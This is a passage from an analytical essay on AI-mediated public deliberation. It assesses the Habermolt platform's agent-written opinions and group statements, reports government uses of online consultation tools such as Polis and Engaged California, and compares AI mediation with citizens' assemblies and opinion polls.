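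That is about 15 opinions per agent. If each would have taken a person five minutes to write, the platform saved its average user an hour and a quarter. Low and colleagues found that opinions within a deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents worked from memory alone, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of that gap is uncertain. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that knew more about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the model was partly filling in views that didn't come from users.

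Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email invites them to review one of its actions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, eight had revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but many had probably never checked. A correction changes only what the agent does in future, so a user whose agent has misrepresented them in 20 deliberations has to fix 20 opinions by hand. The more an agent has participated, the more work this can take.

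Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, on ten deliberations. They report a trade-off between how well a statement represents the agents' users and how easily a policymaker could act on it. Two AI judges rated how easy each statement was to act on, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The platform's own statements averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other, while those from a single prompt asking for specifics averaged 3.9 and 2.9.

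The evidence that specific statements represent people worse is weaker, because the two judges disagreed about how much worse. Both also compared each statement with one from a plain prompt, from each user's point of view. The first judge chose the specific statement over the plain one in only 26% of clear verdicts, and the platform's statement in 62%. For the second judge, the figures were 87% and 93%. If the second judge is right, asking for specifics makes statements only slightly less representative.

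Habermolt takes effort-saving to an extreme. A user's agent can join every open debate, so participation is numerically higher than almost any assembly could afford. But users may not know that a debate took place, let alone have changed their minds in it. The platform saves a user an hour and a quarter, which they would have spent working out what they thought. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people and that the platform leaves most of it to agents.

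### What governments have done with it

In 2025 Bowling Green, a city of about 75,000 people in Kentucky, asked its residents what they wanted to change. According to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*, about 10% of them took part in a roughly month-long online survey, which would be some 7,500 people. One person told Gizmodo that a town hall meeting on the same topics would have drawn 23. An AI tool turned the answers into a policy report, which officials published. Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here’s What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice*, by someone who helped run the exercise, says that no other American city has used Polis, the survey platform, on this scale.

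California's programme, Engaged California, began with a pilot involving survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires. An enthusiastic opinion piece in the Miami Herald, written by people involved in the pilot, reports that moderators had to act on fewer than 5% of posts, mostly spam, and that the survivors set priorities and produced an action plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), also enthusiastic, says residents' input led directly to coordinated action by state and local leaders.

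The state then invited its 247,000 employees to discuss how to make government more efficient. In 2026 it moved on to AI's effects on work. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* describes an open online phase, followed by live forums for a smaller, representative group. This split is sensible because the cheap online phase collects experiences from anyone who wants to contribute, and the more expensive forums give a balanced group time to discuss them.

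Software can summarise comments in seconds, but it doesn't limit how long officials take to decide. Washington, D.C. has tried a platform called deliberation.io to help shape its AI policy. StateScoop reports that after several months, officials were still collecting feedback and had set no end date.

These projects resemble large consultations more than they resemble the Habermas Machine's procedure. They show that online tools can attract far more people than a town hall, but they provide little evidence about whether AI-drafted group statements would work in public decisions.

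Conventional assemblies don't always lead to action either. The Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, reports that the 160 members of its first assembly, on nutrition, met for three weekends and six online evenings in 2023 and 2024. They recommended free school lunches, among other things, but two years later nobody had carried out any of the recommendations, according to *‘I googled it first’*, *Bürgerrat*'s interview with two members. That seems unusual. Among 55 cases for which the OECD had data, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% and none in 11%, although organisers may be more willing to supply data on successes.

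### Compared with what?

How good AI mediation looks depends on what an organiser would otherwise have done.

| Instead of | AI mediation offers | It gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A well-run citizens' assembly | More people, at far less cost and within weeks | Experts, time to learn, personal contact and a detailed report |
| An opinion poll | Reasons in people's own words, and a draft they can criticise | Speed, and respondents who will tick boxes but won't write |
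| No consultation | A considered text with some public input | Little, unless officials treat it as a mandate |

AI mediation loses much of what a citizens' assembly offers. The OECD counts a process as deliberative only if people meet face to face for at least a day, so the 2023 virtual assembly wouldn't qualify. An assembly's final report also contains detailed recommendations, often with a minority report attached, whereas the Habermas Machine produces a paragraph. AI mediation saves less money when compared with a citizens' jury than with the million-euro assemblies usually chosen for comparison. A jury gives a council four days of informed discussion among some 34 people for about €67,000, which is probably worth paying for a contested decision such as where to build a hospital.

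The advantage of AI mediation over a poll is that participants can object to the wording. Poll results are sensitive to how a question is phrased, and a respondent who thinks the question misses the point has no way to say so. Polls are better at measuring how many people hold each view, and a council could run one after the mediation to find out whether residents who didn't take part accept the group statement.

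Most decisions get no public input beyond a comment form or a poorly attended meeting, and for these even a 15-minute round of AI mediation would be an improvement. The danger is that a council that could have afforded a citizens' jury buys the software instead. Supporters can make the tool look good by comparing its price with an assembly's and its depth with a poll's. A council should compare the tool's price and depth with those of whatever it would otherwise have used.
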